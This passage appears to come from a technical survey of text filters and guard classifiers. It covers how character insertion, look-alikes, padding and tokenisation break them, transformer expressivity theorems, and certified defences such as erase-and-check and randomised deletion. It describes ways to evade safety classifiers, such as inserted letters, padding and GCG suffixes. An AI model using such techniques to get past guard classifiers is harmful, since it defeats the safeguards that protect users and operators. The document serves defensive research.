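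Catching repeated letters also requires the larger class. To catch "haaat", the filter has to keep the letter a, and it should allow both an h followed by a long run of a's and a long run of a's followed by a t. By suffix substitution, a plain list then also allows the h, the run and the t together. A filter that can look at neighbouring letters can delete any letter that repeats the one before it, which reduces "haaat" to "hat". It also reduces "hoop" to "hop", so banning either word blocks both.

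A filter should delete junk characters before it collapses repeated letters. In "ha-a-at", no two equal letters are side by side, so collapsing first changes nothing, and the deletion then leaves "haaat". If the junk is deleted first, the filter compares each letter with the last one it kept. It only needs to remember that one letter, but the letter may have been any distance away in the original text, so the comparison isn't limited to a fixed neighbourhood in the input. Linguists have proposed still larger classes in which the decision depends on the part of the tier built so far.

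### Stripping a banned string and blocking the text

Some filters remove a banned string and pass on the rest of the text. This is much weaker than blocking the text, because an attacker can insert the banned string into itself. If a filter makes one pass over "hhatat" and removes "hat", the remaining letters form "hat" again. A filter that blocks would reject "hhatat" because it already contains "hat".

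The filter can repeat the removal until nothing changes. This always ends because each removal shortens the text, but removing "ab" from "aaabbb" takes three passes, and longer strings of the same form take more. A better program reads the text only once. It copies the text one character at a time and deletes the banned word whenever it appears at the end of the copy, so the finished copy never contains the word.

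Repeated removal also requires more memory than any finite-state filter has, whereas blocking "ab" takes three states. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, removing "ab" until none is left deletes the whole text exactly when the brackets balance. Recognising balanced brackets requires counting how many are open, and that number has no limit.

Even thorough stripping damages innocent text, since removing "hat" from "what a day" leaves "w a day". An operator who must pass the text on can instead replace the banned string with a visible mark that no banned string contains. If "ab" is banned, "aabb" becomes "a□b", and the letters around the mark cannot form a new match unless later software deletes the mark.

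A single pass is enough to delete junk symbols because deleting one cannot create another, so running the step again changes nothing. The Unicode Consortium guarantees the same for skeletons, although versions of its data before 7.0 failed in some cases. A pipeline of such steps may still change the text on a second run. If it collapses repeated letters before deleting hyphens, the first run turns "ha-a-at" into "haaat", and the second turns that into "hat". An operator can find such mistakes by running the pipeline twice on sample texts and comparing the results.

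### A test on a Polish safety classifier

Normalisation can also come before a trained classifier. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a Polish model with 124 million parameters, trained to label text in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. In an earlier test, many of the model's remaining mistakes involved altered spelling, such as spaces between letters. These edits break words into unfamiliar tokens. A hardened tokeniser tries to prevent this, while normalisation undoes the edits before the text is tokenised.

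The researchers added a cleaning program, called a canonicaliser, without retraining the model. It converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes into Latin letters, repairs spacing between characters, collapses repeated characters and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone, since turning every 4 into an a would ruin them.

They applied six kinds of edit to 520 harmful prompts and ran the classifier with and without the canonicaliser. The main measure is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories. F1 combines the share of true cases the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro F1 on the unedited prompts was 0.496. The table also shows the share of verdicts, one per category for each prompt, that differ from those on the unedited prompts.

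| Edit | Macro F1 without cleaning | Macro F1 with cleaning | Changed verdicts without cleaning | Changed verdicts with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
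| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The canonicaliser recovered about three quarters of the average loss. Repeated characters and inserted spaces, the two pure insertions, did more damage than any other single edit, and cleaning undid most of that damage. The canonicaliser deliberately does not restore missing accents, so those results are the same in both columns. It recovered only a little over half of the loss from the heavy combination, which is probably the closest of the six to what a determined attacker would send.

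The number of changed verdicts is more reliable evidence than the macro scores. Of 2,600 verdicts, about 226 changed without cleaning and 78 with it. The macro average weights vulgarity and crime equally, although only four of the 520 prompts count as vulgar, so one changed verdict in that category can noticeably move the score.

The experiment does not measure added false alarms, because the test set has no safe texts and so no innocent sentences that the spacing repair could turn into something alarming, as deleting spaces does with "with a tray".

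Górski and colleagues describe the measurement as a "partly closed loop". They wrote both the edits and the program that reverses them, and the classifier had already seen three of the six kinds of edit in training. They therefore claim only that the defence works against the kinds of edit they can generate, not against an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker could simply insert an ordinary letter into a word, such as the x in "hxat", because none of the canonicaliser's steps removes it.

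## Trained text classifiers and inserted characters

A guard classifier is a trained model that labels prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless. An inserted x can get "hxat" past such a model, as it can past a word list. The proof that no finite list of substrings covers every gap assumes a window of fixed length, so it does not apply to a modern classifier that can process a whole prompt at once. Whether the classifier misses "hxat" depends on what its architecture can express, what it learned in training, and how the tokeniser processes the word.

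### What a transformer can express

Most current guard classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A transformer represents each symbol of the text as a list of numbers and updates these lists in several layers. In each layer, every position receives information from other positions through units called attention heads, which give the most weight to the positions they score highest. Those positions may be adjacent or a thousand symbols away, so a long gap is not an obstacle in itself.

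Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, prove which languages one kind of transformer can recognise. The answer is the star-free languages, the class whose definitions do without unlimited repetition. It includes every substring blocklist, every subsequence blocklist and every rule that deletes junk before matching. The theorem makes three assumptions:

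- Hard attention. Each head takes information from a single position, the one with the highest score, and breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or the rightmost.
- Strict masking. A position can look only at positions on one side of it, and not at itself.
- No position embeddings. Nothing in the input tells the model where in the text a symbol stands.

The proof translates small programs into transformers. Such a program for the substring "hat" needs three steps. It first marks each a that comes right after an h. It then marks each t that comes right after a marked a. Finally, it checks whether the text contains a marked t.

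The program for the subsequence rule is almost the same. It marks each "a" that has an "h" anywhere before it, then each "t" that has a marked "a" anywhere before it. On "h-a-t", the substring program marks nothing, because a hyphen comes immediately before both the "a" and the "t", while the subsequence program marks the "a" and then the "t". The two rules therefore need the same number of layers in this kind of transformer.

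These classifiers still cannot apply some simple rules, such as the ban on "hat" except inside quotation marks, which is not star-free. Yang and colleagues show that one type of position embedding lets them apply more rules, such as "the text has an even number of symbols", but not the ban on "hat".

In standard transformers a position can also attend to itself, which weakens the model. Yang and colleagues prove that, without position embeddings, such a transformer recognises only those star-free languages where repeating a symbol in place never changes whether a string belongs to the language. It can therefore express the subsequence rule for "hat" but not the substring rule, since "haat" does not contain the substring "hat". It can express neither rule for "hoop", because it cannot distinguish "hoop" from "hop".

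Yang and colleagues prove that extra layers always help, using a rule that deletes every c from a text and then looks for a run of a's. For any given number of layers, detecting a long enough run requires more layers.

### Soft attention and neighbouring letters

Real transformers use soft attention, in which a head takes a weighted average over many positions, so the theorem about star-free languages does not cover them. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, prove a matching result for soft attention with strict masking, no position embeddings and fixed-precision numbers, as on a real computer. The only thing such a model can check about order is whether something occurred at some earlier position.

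The paper also describes the limit in terms of machines. The model can recognise a regular language if and only if the smallest machine for that language never returns to a state it has left. The subsequence machine for "hat" meets this condition because its pointer only moves forwards, but the substring machine can move from the start state to state "h" and back again.

This transformer can express any subsequence blocklist, but it cannot express a ban on the substring "hat". Word lists have the opposite limit, because a finite list of substrings cannot express a subsequence rule.

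Hard-attention and soft-attention heads differ in how they find a neighbouring character. A hard-attention head can give every earlier position the same score, and its tie-break then selects the nearest. A soft-attention head has no tie-break, so positions with equal scores receive equal weight. It can therefore detect that an h came earlier, but not that the h came immediately before.

Fixed precision creates another difficulty. If a text contains a huge number of h's, each one's share of the attention is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the head detects none of them. An attacker could in principle cause this by padding a text with one of the banned word's own letters. Li and Cotterell's proof avoids the problem with a second layer:

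1. The first head looks for earlier h's. It works at positions that have only a few h's before them.
2. The model marks every h at which the first head detected another h. There are only a limited number of these, because the first head stops working further along.
3. A head in the next layer looks for the marked h's, which are few enough to detect.
4. The model concludes that an h came earlier if either head finds one.

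Li and Cotterell then trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They ran each experiment with five random starting points and three learning rates. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one symbol at a time and update a memory. The transformer's best run scored 100% on a piecewise testable language but 62.1% on a locally testable one. On a language that depends on whether a count is odd or even, its best score was 52.1%. The LSTM's best runs scored 100% on all three languages, so the training data was sufficient.

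Adding local attention to a transformer's ordinary, global attention removes the weakness. A local head can attend only to a fixed number of preceding positions. Designers usually adopt local attention to save computation, but Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that the combination also lets the model recognise more languages than global attention alone, including all the locally testable ones. Local attention alone is much weaker, because the model's classification then depends only on the last few symbols. The table gives their results for models without position embeddings, whose local heads could look back one symbol. "Learned" means perfect accuracy on strings of up to 500 symbols.

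| Rule | Global attention only | Local attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "ab" as a subsequence | learned | not learned | learned |
| contains "ab" as a substring | not learned | not learned | learned |
| ends in "ab" | not learned | learned | learned |

Models with both kinds of attention learned the substring rule when the local heads could attend up to two symbols back, but not when they could attend up to four back. The theory predicts that one symbol is best, because averaging over four positions loses the information about which of them held the a.

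Position encodings could in theory compensate for missing local attention, because a head with access to each symbol's position can pick out the preceding symbol. In the experiments, neither of two common encodings compensated for it in models with only global attention, and both often made results worse. Li and Cotterell call the role of position encodings less clear-cut than their other findings.

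These theorems do not describe guard classifiers exactly, because they assume that each position can attend in only one direction. Many classifiers build on encoder models such as BERT, in which each position can attend in both. But none of the limits proved so far excludes subsequence rules. If a guard classifier misses "hxat", the likely causes are its training and its input.

### What networks learn from examples

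An architecture that can express a rule may still fail to learn it. In 2017 experiments by Avcu and colleagues, recurrent networks had trouble with the more complex subsequence rules. Simple recurrent networks did about as well as LSTMs in many of the experiments and better on the most complex rule, even though LSTMs are designed to remember symbols from much earlier in a string, which should have helped with these rules.

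Six languages are too few for a general conclusion. Two of the same researchers later helped build a much larger test, *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,800 languages from 16 classes, including 90 strictly local and 90 strictly piecewise languages. The alphabets have 4, 16 or 64 symbols, and the banned strings in these two classes are up to six symbols long. Software checked that each language belonged to its class and to no simpler or unrelated one.

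The team designed the languages by hand because, on average, about 88% of the machines they generated at random encoded strictly local rules. A benchmark built from random machines would mostly have tested substring bans.

For each language, the team prepared training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, with 20 to 29 symbols in each string. Half the strings in each set belonged to the language and half did not. Random guessing would score 50%. The team trained four types of network on every set: simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs (a simpler variant of the LSTM) and transformers. This produced 21,600 networks in total.

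| Class | Typical rule | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| strictly local | ban some substrings | 86.2% |
| piecewise testable | combine subsequence tests with "and", "or" and "not" | 86.2% |
| locally testable | combine substring tests in the same way | 85.5% |
| tier-based strictly local | delete junk, then ban some substrings | 83.9% |
| strictly piecewise | ban some subsequences | 81.6% |
| counting in cycles | require an even number of a's | 77.0% |

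Networks learned plain substring bans better than plain subsequence bans, by 4.6 percentage points, and the team's statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the piecewise testable rules, which also depend on subsequences, were as easy as the substring bans. When the team grouped all the classes by the kind of test they use, the substring group scored 85.1% and the subsequence group 83.6%. That difference was significant for all the networks together but not for any one type of network. (The paper's concluding section states the comparison the wrong way round, but its tables and discussion agree that substring rules were easier.)

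Subsequence rules are slightly harder to learn. Rules that need larger machines were also harder to learn on average, but this correlation was weak over the whole benchmark. For example, checking for an even number of a's takes only two states, but rules of that kind were the hardest in the benchmark.

The choice of test strings made a much larger difference. Each network was tested on short strings of the same lengths as in training and on long strings of 31 to 50 symbols. Some test sets contained random strings, while others contained pairs that differed by a single edit, with one string in the language and the other outside it.

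| Test strings | All networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| short, random | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| long, random | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| short, pairs one edit apart | 78.1% | 75.8% |
| long, pairs one edit apart | 73.4% | 69.0% |

On short strings, transformers misclassified about one in 26 random strings, but nearly one in four when the strings came in pairs one edit apart. Van der Poel and colleagues conclude that a high score on random strings does not show that a network has learned the rule. The network may instead have learned a shortcut, such as the typical letter frequencies of strings in the language, which a single edit barely changes.

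The same could happen to a guard classifier. Its developer may measure high accuracy on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, while an attacker chooses a prompt that differs by one edit from a prompt the classifier blocks. However, the benchmark tests for only one of the two errors the developer needs to know about. Its pairs show whether a network's answer changes when an edit changes the correct answer. An attacker who turns "hat" into "hxat" relies on the opposite error, in which the network's answer changes although the correct answer stays the same.

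Average accuracy rose with more training data, although with diminishing returns, from 76.9% with 1,000 strings to 85.4% with 10,000 and 88.7% with 100,000. GRUs averaged 90.6% and transformers 82.6%, although the transformers had over a million adjustable parameters and the GRUs fewer than 15,000.

These networks were trained from scratch on only artificial strings. A guard classifier usually starts from a model already trained on a large amount of real text, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current guard fails. The pattern across test sets is more likely to apply to current guards than the exact scores are.

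*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) studies how much data a transformer needs, using the same past-only logic as Li and Cotterell. Its subtitle is "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones". If that holds for real classifiers, developers who want a guard to cope with padding should include some long padded texts in its training data.

### How one character changes the input

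The networks in these experiments take single symbols as input, whereas a guard classifier takes tokens. An inserted character disrupts the classifier mainly by changing how the text is split into tokens.

Suppose a tokeniser has a single token for "fedora". It replaces the word with that token's number, say 4127, so the classifier never receives the six letters. During training, 4127 appeared in many sentences about hats, and the classifier learned its meaning from them. If someone writes "fed-ora", the tokeniser has no single token for the string and might produce three, for "fed", "-" and "ora". Their numbers are unrelated to 4127. The classifier learned "fed" from sentences about feeding animals, and "ora" may have appeared mostly as a fragment of other words.

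Inserting a character replaces tokens, so even a classifier that had perfectly learned a subsequence rule over tokens would miss the edited text.

A transformer receives all three tokens of "fed-ora" and can combine them, so it doesn't have the limitation of a word list, which misses a word when the gap is longer than its window. To recognise the word, the transformer needs either training examples that teach it to combine these tokens or input in which the word is not split this way.

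Training examples can cover only a small part of the possible insertions. With the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard, there are up to 475 ways to insert one character between two letters of "fedora", and about 7.7 billion ways to fill all five gaps with one character each. Different inserted characters can also split the word into different tokens. The classifier therefore has to generalise to variants missing from its training data.

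The classifier has to learn which insertions leave the word readable, because if it ignored every insertion, it would block the remark about the bus. This distinction depends on the reader and is harder to teach than a fixed rule.

Górski and colleagues' test of a Polish safety classifier gives some evidence that the input is the main problem. Cleaning the text undid most of the damage from inserted spaces without retraining, so the model could already classify most of those prompts as it did the originals, provided it received familiar tokens.

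Cleaning works only for characters that the operator is willing to delete. Another option is to change the tokeniser so that an altered word produces tokens closer to those of the original. Meta's PromptGuard 2 (2025), a classifier that detects attacks on language models, uses such a tokeniser. A more radical option is to have the classifier read characters instead of tokens, so that an inserted character adds one symbol and leaves the others unchanged. This takes much more computation, because the computation for global attention grows with the square of the number of symbols. If a token averages four characters, the classifier has four times as many symbols to process and needs about 16 times as much computation for attention.

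An operator can also treat broken tokens as a warning sign. A tokeniser uses long tokens for common words and short ones for strings outside its vocabulary, so padding lowers the average number of characters per token. In Zhuo and colleagues' example, the average for "the" falls from three characters per token to one. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a detector based on this average.

A detector based on the ratio of characters to tokens does not depend on the text's meaning, but it measures only the amount of padding, not what the padding hides. Suppose a message has 300 characters and 75 tokens, or 4.0 characters per token. If an attacker inserts an invisible character after every letter and each character becomes a separate token, the ratio falls to 1.0, which is easy to detect. If the attacker only changes "fedora" to "fed-ora", the message has 301 characters and 77 tokens, and the ratio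 is still 3.9. A threshold strict enough to catch that change would also block innocent messages that contain a few rare names, typos or web addresses.

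## Classifiers with guarantees against insertions

A certificate is a proof that no edit up to a stated size can change a classifier's verdict. Retraining, cleaning and detectors for broken tokens can make a guard classifier harder to evade, but they don't provide such a proof. Erase-and-check and randomised deletion can both add a certificate to an existing classifier without access to its internals. Both delete tokens from the text and run the classifier on what remains. Erase-and-check blocks the text if the classifier flags any of the shortened versions, while randomised deletion takes a vote among the classifier's verdicts.

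### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues designed erase-and-check for prompts to language models. The operator starts with an ordinary safety filter and chooses d, the largest number of inserted tokens that the guarantee has to cover. When a prompt arrives, the program takes four steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Make every shortened version that results from deleting between one and d tokens, keeping the others in order.
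3. Run the filter on each shortened version.
4. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any of these texts.

Suppose each word is a token, the filter flags "sell red hats", and an attacker sends "sell big red old hats". With d = 2, the program makes five versions with one word missing and ten with two words missing. One of the ten is "sell red hats", so the program blocks the prompt.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the filter flags a prompt P and an attacker inserts at most d tokens into it. Removing exactly those tokens gives P, so P is one of the shortened versions. The filter flags it, and the program blocks the altered prompt.

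The proof doesn't depend on which tokens the attacker inserts or how the attacker found them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the program covers all of these suffixes by deleting one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20.

Some filters, such as a language model, can give different answers to the same prompt. With such a filter, erase-and-check is guaranteed to be at least as likely to block the altered prompt as the filter is to flag the original.

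### Which texts it blocks

Erase-and-check blocks exactly those texts that the filter flags or that an attacker can make from a flagged text with at most d insertions. If the filter looks for the substring "hat" and each character is a token, then d = 2 blocks any text that contains h, a and t in order with at most two other characters between them in total. A finite list of banned substrings could block the same texts, and "h---at" gets through because it has three inserted characters.

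If d has no limit, the program checks every subsequence of the prompt, and the set of texts it blocks is closed under insertion. The program therefore enforces some finite list of banned token subsequences and has all the false positives of such a list. If the filter flags the token "fedora", the program blocks every text that contains it. If the filter flags "sell hats", the program also blocks "sell the house but keep the hats".

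Even a small d forces some false positives. Suppose a filter rightly flags "explain how to sell hats". The prompt "explain how not to sell hats" adds only one word, so if the filter has a guarantee against one inserted word, it must block this prompt too, however good its classifier is.

### The number of checks

The amount of computation required depends on where the attacker can insert tokens. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the prompt received, including any the attacker added.

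| Where the attacker can insert tokens | Shortened versions to check | n = 30, d = 3 | n = 100, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the end | d | 3 | 3 |
| in one unbroken block | nd − d(d − 1)/2 | 87 | 297 |
| anywhere | C(n, 1) + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d) | 4,525 | 166,750 |

For scattered insertions, the program has to try removing every set of up to d tokens. With d = 3, a prompt of 30 tokens has 30 single tokens, 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, which makes 4,525 shortened versions. A prompt of 100 tokens has 166,750 shortened versions.

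For up to d scattered insertions in a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows roughly as nᵈ. Covering 20 scattered insertions in a 100-token prompt would take about 7 × 10²⁰ checks, or over 20 million years at a million checks per second. If the attacker inserts k blocks of up to d tokens each, the number of checks grows as (nd)ᵏ, which falls between the numbers for a single block and for scattered insertions.

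### Results from 2023

Kumar and colleagues tested the method with two filters. They instructed Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, to label each prompt as harmful or not, and they trained DistilBERT, a small, fast version of BERT, for the same task. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests.

The certified detection rate can be measured without running attacks, because a filter that flags a harmful prompt is guaranteed to flag every version of it with up to d insertions. The rate is therefore the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter flags. Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 prompts, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 that Kumar and colleagues had kept out of its training data. These rates are the same for every d and for all three kinds of insertion. DistilBERT's perfect score on 120 prompts is still consistent with a true rate as low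 as about 97.5%.

Detection rates mean little without the results on safe prompts. With protection against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the program passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. For one inserted block of up to 30 tokens, it passed 98.3% with DistilBERT and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Scattered insertions took far longer:

| Largest number of scattered insertions (d) | Safe prompts passed, DistilBERT | Seconds per prompt |
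|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

These prompts were very short. The safe ones averaged 14 tokens and the longest had 30. A 100-token prompt with d = 6 needs about 1.3 billion checks, so the method is already near its practical limit in the table, even on fast hardware.

More checks also mean more chances for a false positive. If the filter's errors on the shortened versions were independent, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one text in 17 million for the program to block fewer than 1% of safe 100-token prompts with d = 3. The errors are not independent, because a filter that passes a text usually passes most of its fragments. To prevent errors on fragments, Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short or incomplete, and they trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts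 labelled as safe. Llama 2 still made more errors as the number of checks rose.

The safe prompts were probably easier to classify than real messages. ChatGPT wrote them, and they include questions about Marie Curie and solar energy, which hardly resemble anything in AdvBench. A fairer test would include innocent prompts that are a word or two away from harmful ones, because the guarantee can force the program to block them.

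### Faster versions without a guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also tried three shortcuts that check only some of the shortened versions. They tested these shortcuts against suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that repeatedly swaps tokens to lower the classifier's score for harm. Without any defence, 12-token suffixes got every harmful prompt past DistilBERT, which had flagged all of the prompts before the suffixes were added.

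- RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened versions. With a sample of 30%, it detected over 90% of the attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds each.
- GreedyEC tries deleting each token in turn and keeps the deletion that most raises the score for harm, then repeats the process on the shorter text. After nine rounds, it detected over 94% of the attacked prompts in less than 0.06 seconds each and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones.
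- GradEC gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and uses the classifier's gradients to find which weights to reduce. It detected 76% after 100 steps.

RandEC's sample contains the exact original prompt only about 30% of the time. Its detection rate is still over 90%, so DistilBERT must often recognise a harmful prompt when part of the suffix remains or a little of the prompt is missing. GreedyEC needs only about n checks per round regardless of where the attacker inserts tokens, so it is the most practical of the three for scattered insertions. However, the attack targeted only DistilBERT. An attacker who knows that GreedyEC is running could look for tokens that cause it to delete the wrong ones, and no proof rules this out.

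### Taking a vote among random deletions

A majority vote prevents one mistake on a fragment from blocking a safe prompt, but Kumar and colleagues show that it weakens the guarantee against suffixes. With this vote, a program that deletes up to d tokens from the end can certify a suffix of at most d/2 tokens, because the classifier may pass every version that still contains part of the suffix.

With voting, a program can estimate the result from a random sample instead of checking every shortened version. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses this to build a certificate from random deletions. It makes many copies of the text, deletes each token of each copy independently with probability p, and runs the classifier on every copy. It blocks the text if the share of flagged copies reaches a threshold ν, normally one half.

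Let μ be the probability that the classifier flags a random thinned copy of the original text. Suppose an attacker inserts r tokens. The program deletes each token independently with probability p, so it deletes all r inserted tokens with probability pʳ. Because the deletions are independent, the remaining text is then a random thinned copy of the original, which the classifier flags with probability μ. The classifier therefore flags a random thinned copy of the altered text with probability at least pʳμ.

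The attacker can change the expected share of flagged copies by at most 1 − pʳ, the probability that at least one inserted token survives. This bound covers both the worst case, in which the classifier passes every copy that still contains an inserted token, and the opposite case, in which it flags all of them.

The program keeps blocking the text as long as pʳμ is at least ν. Solving for r gives the certificate:

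r = ⌊log(ν/μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose p = 0.9 and the classifier flags 95% of the thinned copies of a text. With a threshold of one half, the formula gives 6.09, so the certificate covers six inserted tokens. After six insertions, at least 0.9⁶ × 0.95, or 50.5%, of the copies are still flagged in expectation. After seven, the guaranteed share is 45.4%, which is below the threshold.

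Deletion also protects against other edits. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the program deletes all r new tokens with probability pʳ, and the remaining text could equally have come from the original with the r old tokens deleted. The guaranteed share is μ − 1 + pʳ, slightly lower than for insertions. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. In the example, the certificate falls from six edits to five.

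Computing μ exactly would require running the classifier on all 2ⁿ thinned versions of a text of n tokens. The program instead estimates μ from a sample of them and uses a cautious lower bound in the formula. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, while the certificate from erase-and-check with a fixed classifier is certain.

An operator sees only the text the attacker sent, not the original. If the vote passes a text with a certificate of five edits, it would also pass every text within five edits of that one. The attacker therefore cannot have produced the text by making five or fewer insertions in a text that the vote would block.

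### How the deletion rate sets the certificate

Since μ is at most 1, the certificate cannot exceed log ν / log p, however good the classifier is. A larger certificate requires a higher deletion rate, which leaves the classifier less text to judge. Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off on malware detection, where a classifier reads a program file as a string of bytes and the attacker edits the file. The table gives their results on one collection of Windows programs and the largest certificate each rate allows with a threshold of one half.

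| Deletion rate | Largest possible certificate (bytes) | Median certificate (bytes) | Accuracy on unaltered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| no deletion | none | none | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median certificates are almost as large as the formula allows, so the classifier's votes were nearly unanimous on most files. The classifier could still distinguish malware from harmless programs with 99.5% of the bytes deleted because the files are long, and a file of 250,000 bytes, for example, would have about 1,250 left.

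At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median certificate covers only about 0.06% of a file's length, but hand-written patterns can depend on equally small parts of a file. Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules for YARA, a pattern-matching tool common in malware analysis, and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker can escape such a rule by editing those bytes. By contrast, for 91% of files, the classifier with random deletion gives the correct label and guarantees that editing up to 128 bytes won't change it.

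Lowering the threshold for blocking strengthens protection against missed detections. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, blocking a text when 5% of the thinned copies are flagged raises the largest possible certificate for a blocked text from 138 edits to 597. Huang and colleagues adjusted their thresholds this way and obtained a median certificate of up to 582 bytes for malware with no loss of accuracy. The adjustment shrinks the certificate for harmless files, but attackers have little reason to disguise those as malware.

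At the lowest threshold, the program blocks a text if the classifier flags any of its possible thinned copies. This is erase-and-check with no limit on d, and its certificate covers any number of insertions. The operator's choice of threshold sets where the filter falls between an ordinary classifier with a majority vote and a full subsequence rule.

Short prompts are much harder to protect with votes. At a deletion rate of 90%, a typical copy of a 15-token prompt, about the average length in AdvBench, keeps one or two tokens, and about a fifth of the copies are empty. Unless the classifier flags the empty text, it can flag at most 79% of the copies, which limits the certificate to four insertions with a majority vote. To certify four insertions, it would have to flag nearly all one-word fragments of the prompt, including words like "the".

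### Certificates for ordinary text

The first version of the method worked only for two classes and had been tested only on malware. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any number of classes and applied it to English text. It counts edits in words separated by spaces and uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on thinned texts. For each text, the program classifies 1,000 thinned copies to choose a class and another 4,000 to calculate the certificate.

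| Task | Average length (words) | Deletion rate | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median certificate (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

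The spam filter loses almost no accuracy, and its median certificate is the largest that a rate of 90% allows. Film reviews are about the same length, but the review classifier loses five percentage points of accuracy and its certificate covers only two words. Huang and colleagues suggest that a single word such as "not" can determine how a review is classified, whereas evidence of spam or fake news is spread across the whole text. Whether a request is harmful can also depend on one or two words, so a guard classifier would probably behave more like the review classifier.

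The certificates cover edits of only a few words, but the method also helps against larger ones. DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters inside words, reduced the accuracy of the ordinary spam classifier to 80.2%, while the one with random deletion scored 94.3%. On news topics, the same attack reduced the ordinary classifier to 43.5% and the one with random deletion to 56.9%. These figures may overstate the strength of the defence, because the researchers counted an attack as a failure if it ran for more than ten minutes, and voting makes each step of an attack slower.

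A fixed deletion rate suits texts of one length. Deleting 90% of the words leaves about 100 words of a 1,000-word email, which is more than the classifier needs, but only about three words of a 30-word message. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a higher rate for longer texts. It deletes each word of an n-word text with probability 1 − k/n, which leaves k words on average, or with a chosen minimum probability if that is higher. For spam, k was 23 and the minimum was 90%, so it deletes about 97.7% of the words in a 1,000-word email.

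This makes the proof harder, because inserting words lengthens the text and so raises the deletion rate. The simple factor pʳ no longer applies, so for each possible number of insertions, deletions and replacements, the program calculates the lowest vote that any classifier could give the altered text while still giving the original the vote it received.

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to search for the best number of words to keep for each group. The table compares both versions with a fixed rate of 90%. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered text, then the average certificate in words, counting misclassified texts as zero.

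| Task | No deletion | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-star ratings (Yelp) | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

(The paper's main results table prints the wrong names for the film and spam results, but a second table makes clear which is which.)

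AdaptDel+ more than doubles the average certificate for spam and unreliable news. For unreliable news, it also raises the error rate from 0.8% without deletion to 4.9%. On Yelp, all three methods lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and their average certificates are one word or less. Raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate to 95% increases its average certificate on Yelp to 1.41 words but lowers accuracy to 48.4%. For spam, the same change brings the average certificate to 11.58 words, with an accuracy of 97.7%.

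Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate rises by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This increase amounts to only about five more edited words, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and hundreds of places to edit, each additional edited word multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million.

### Gaps in the guarantees

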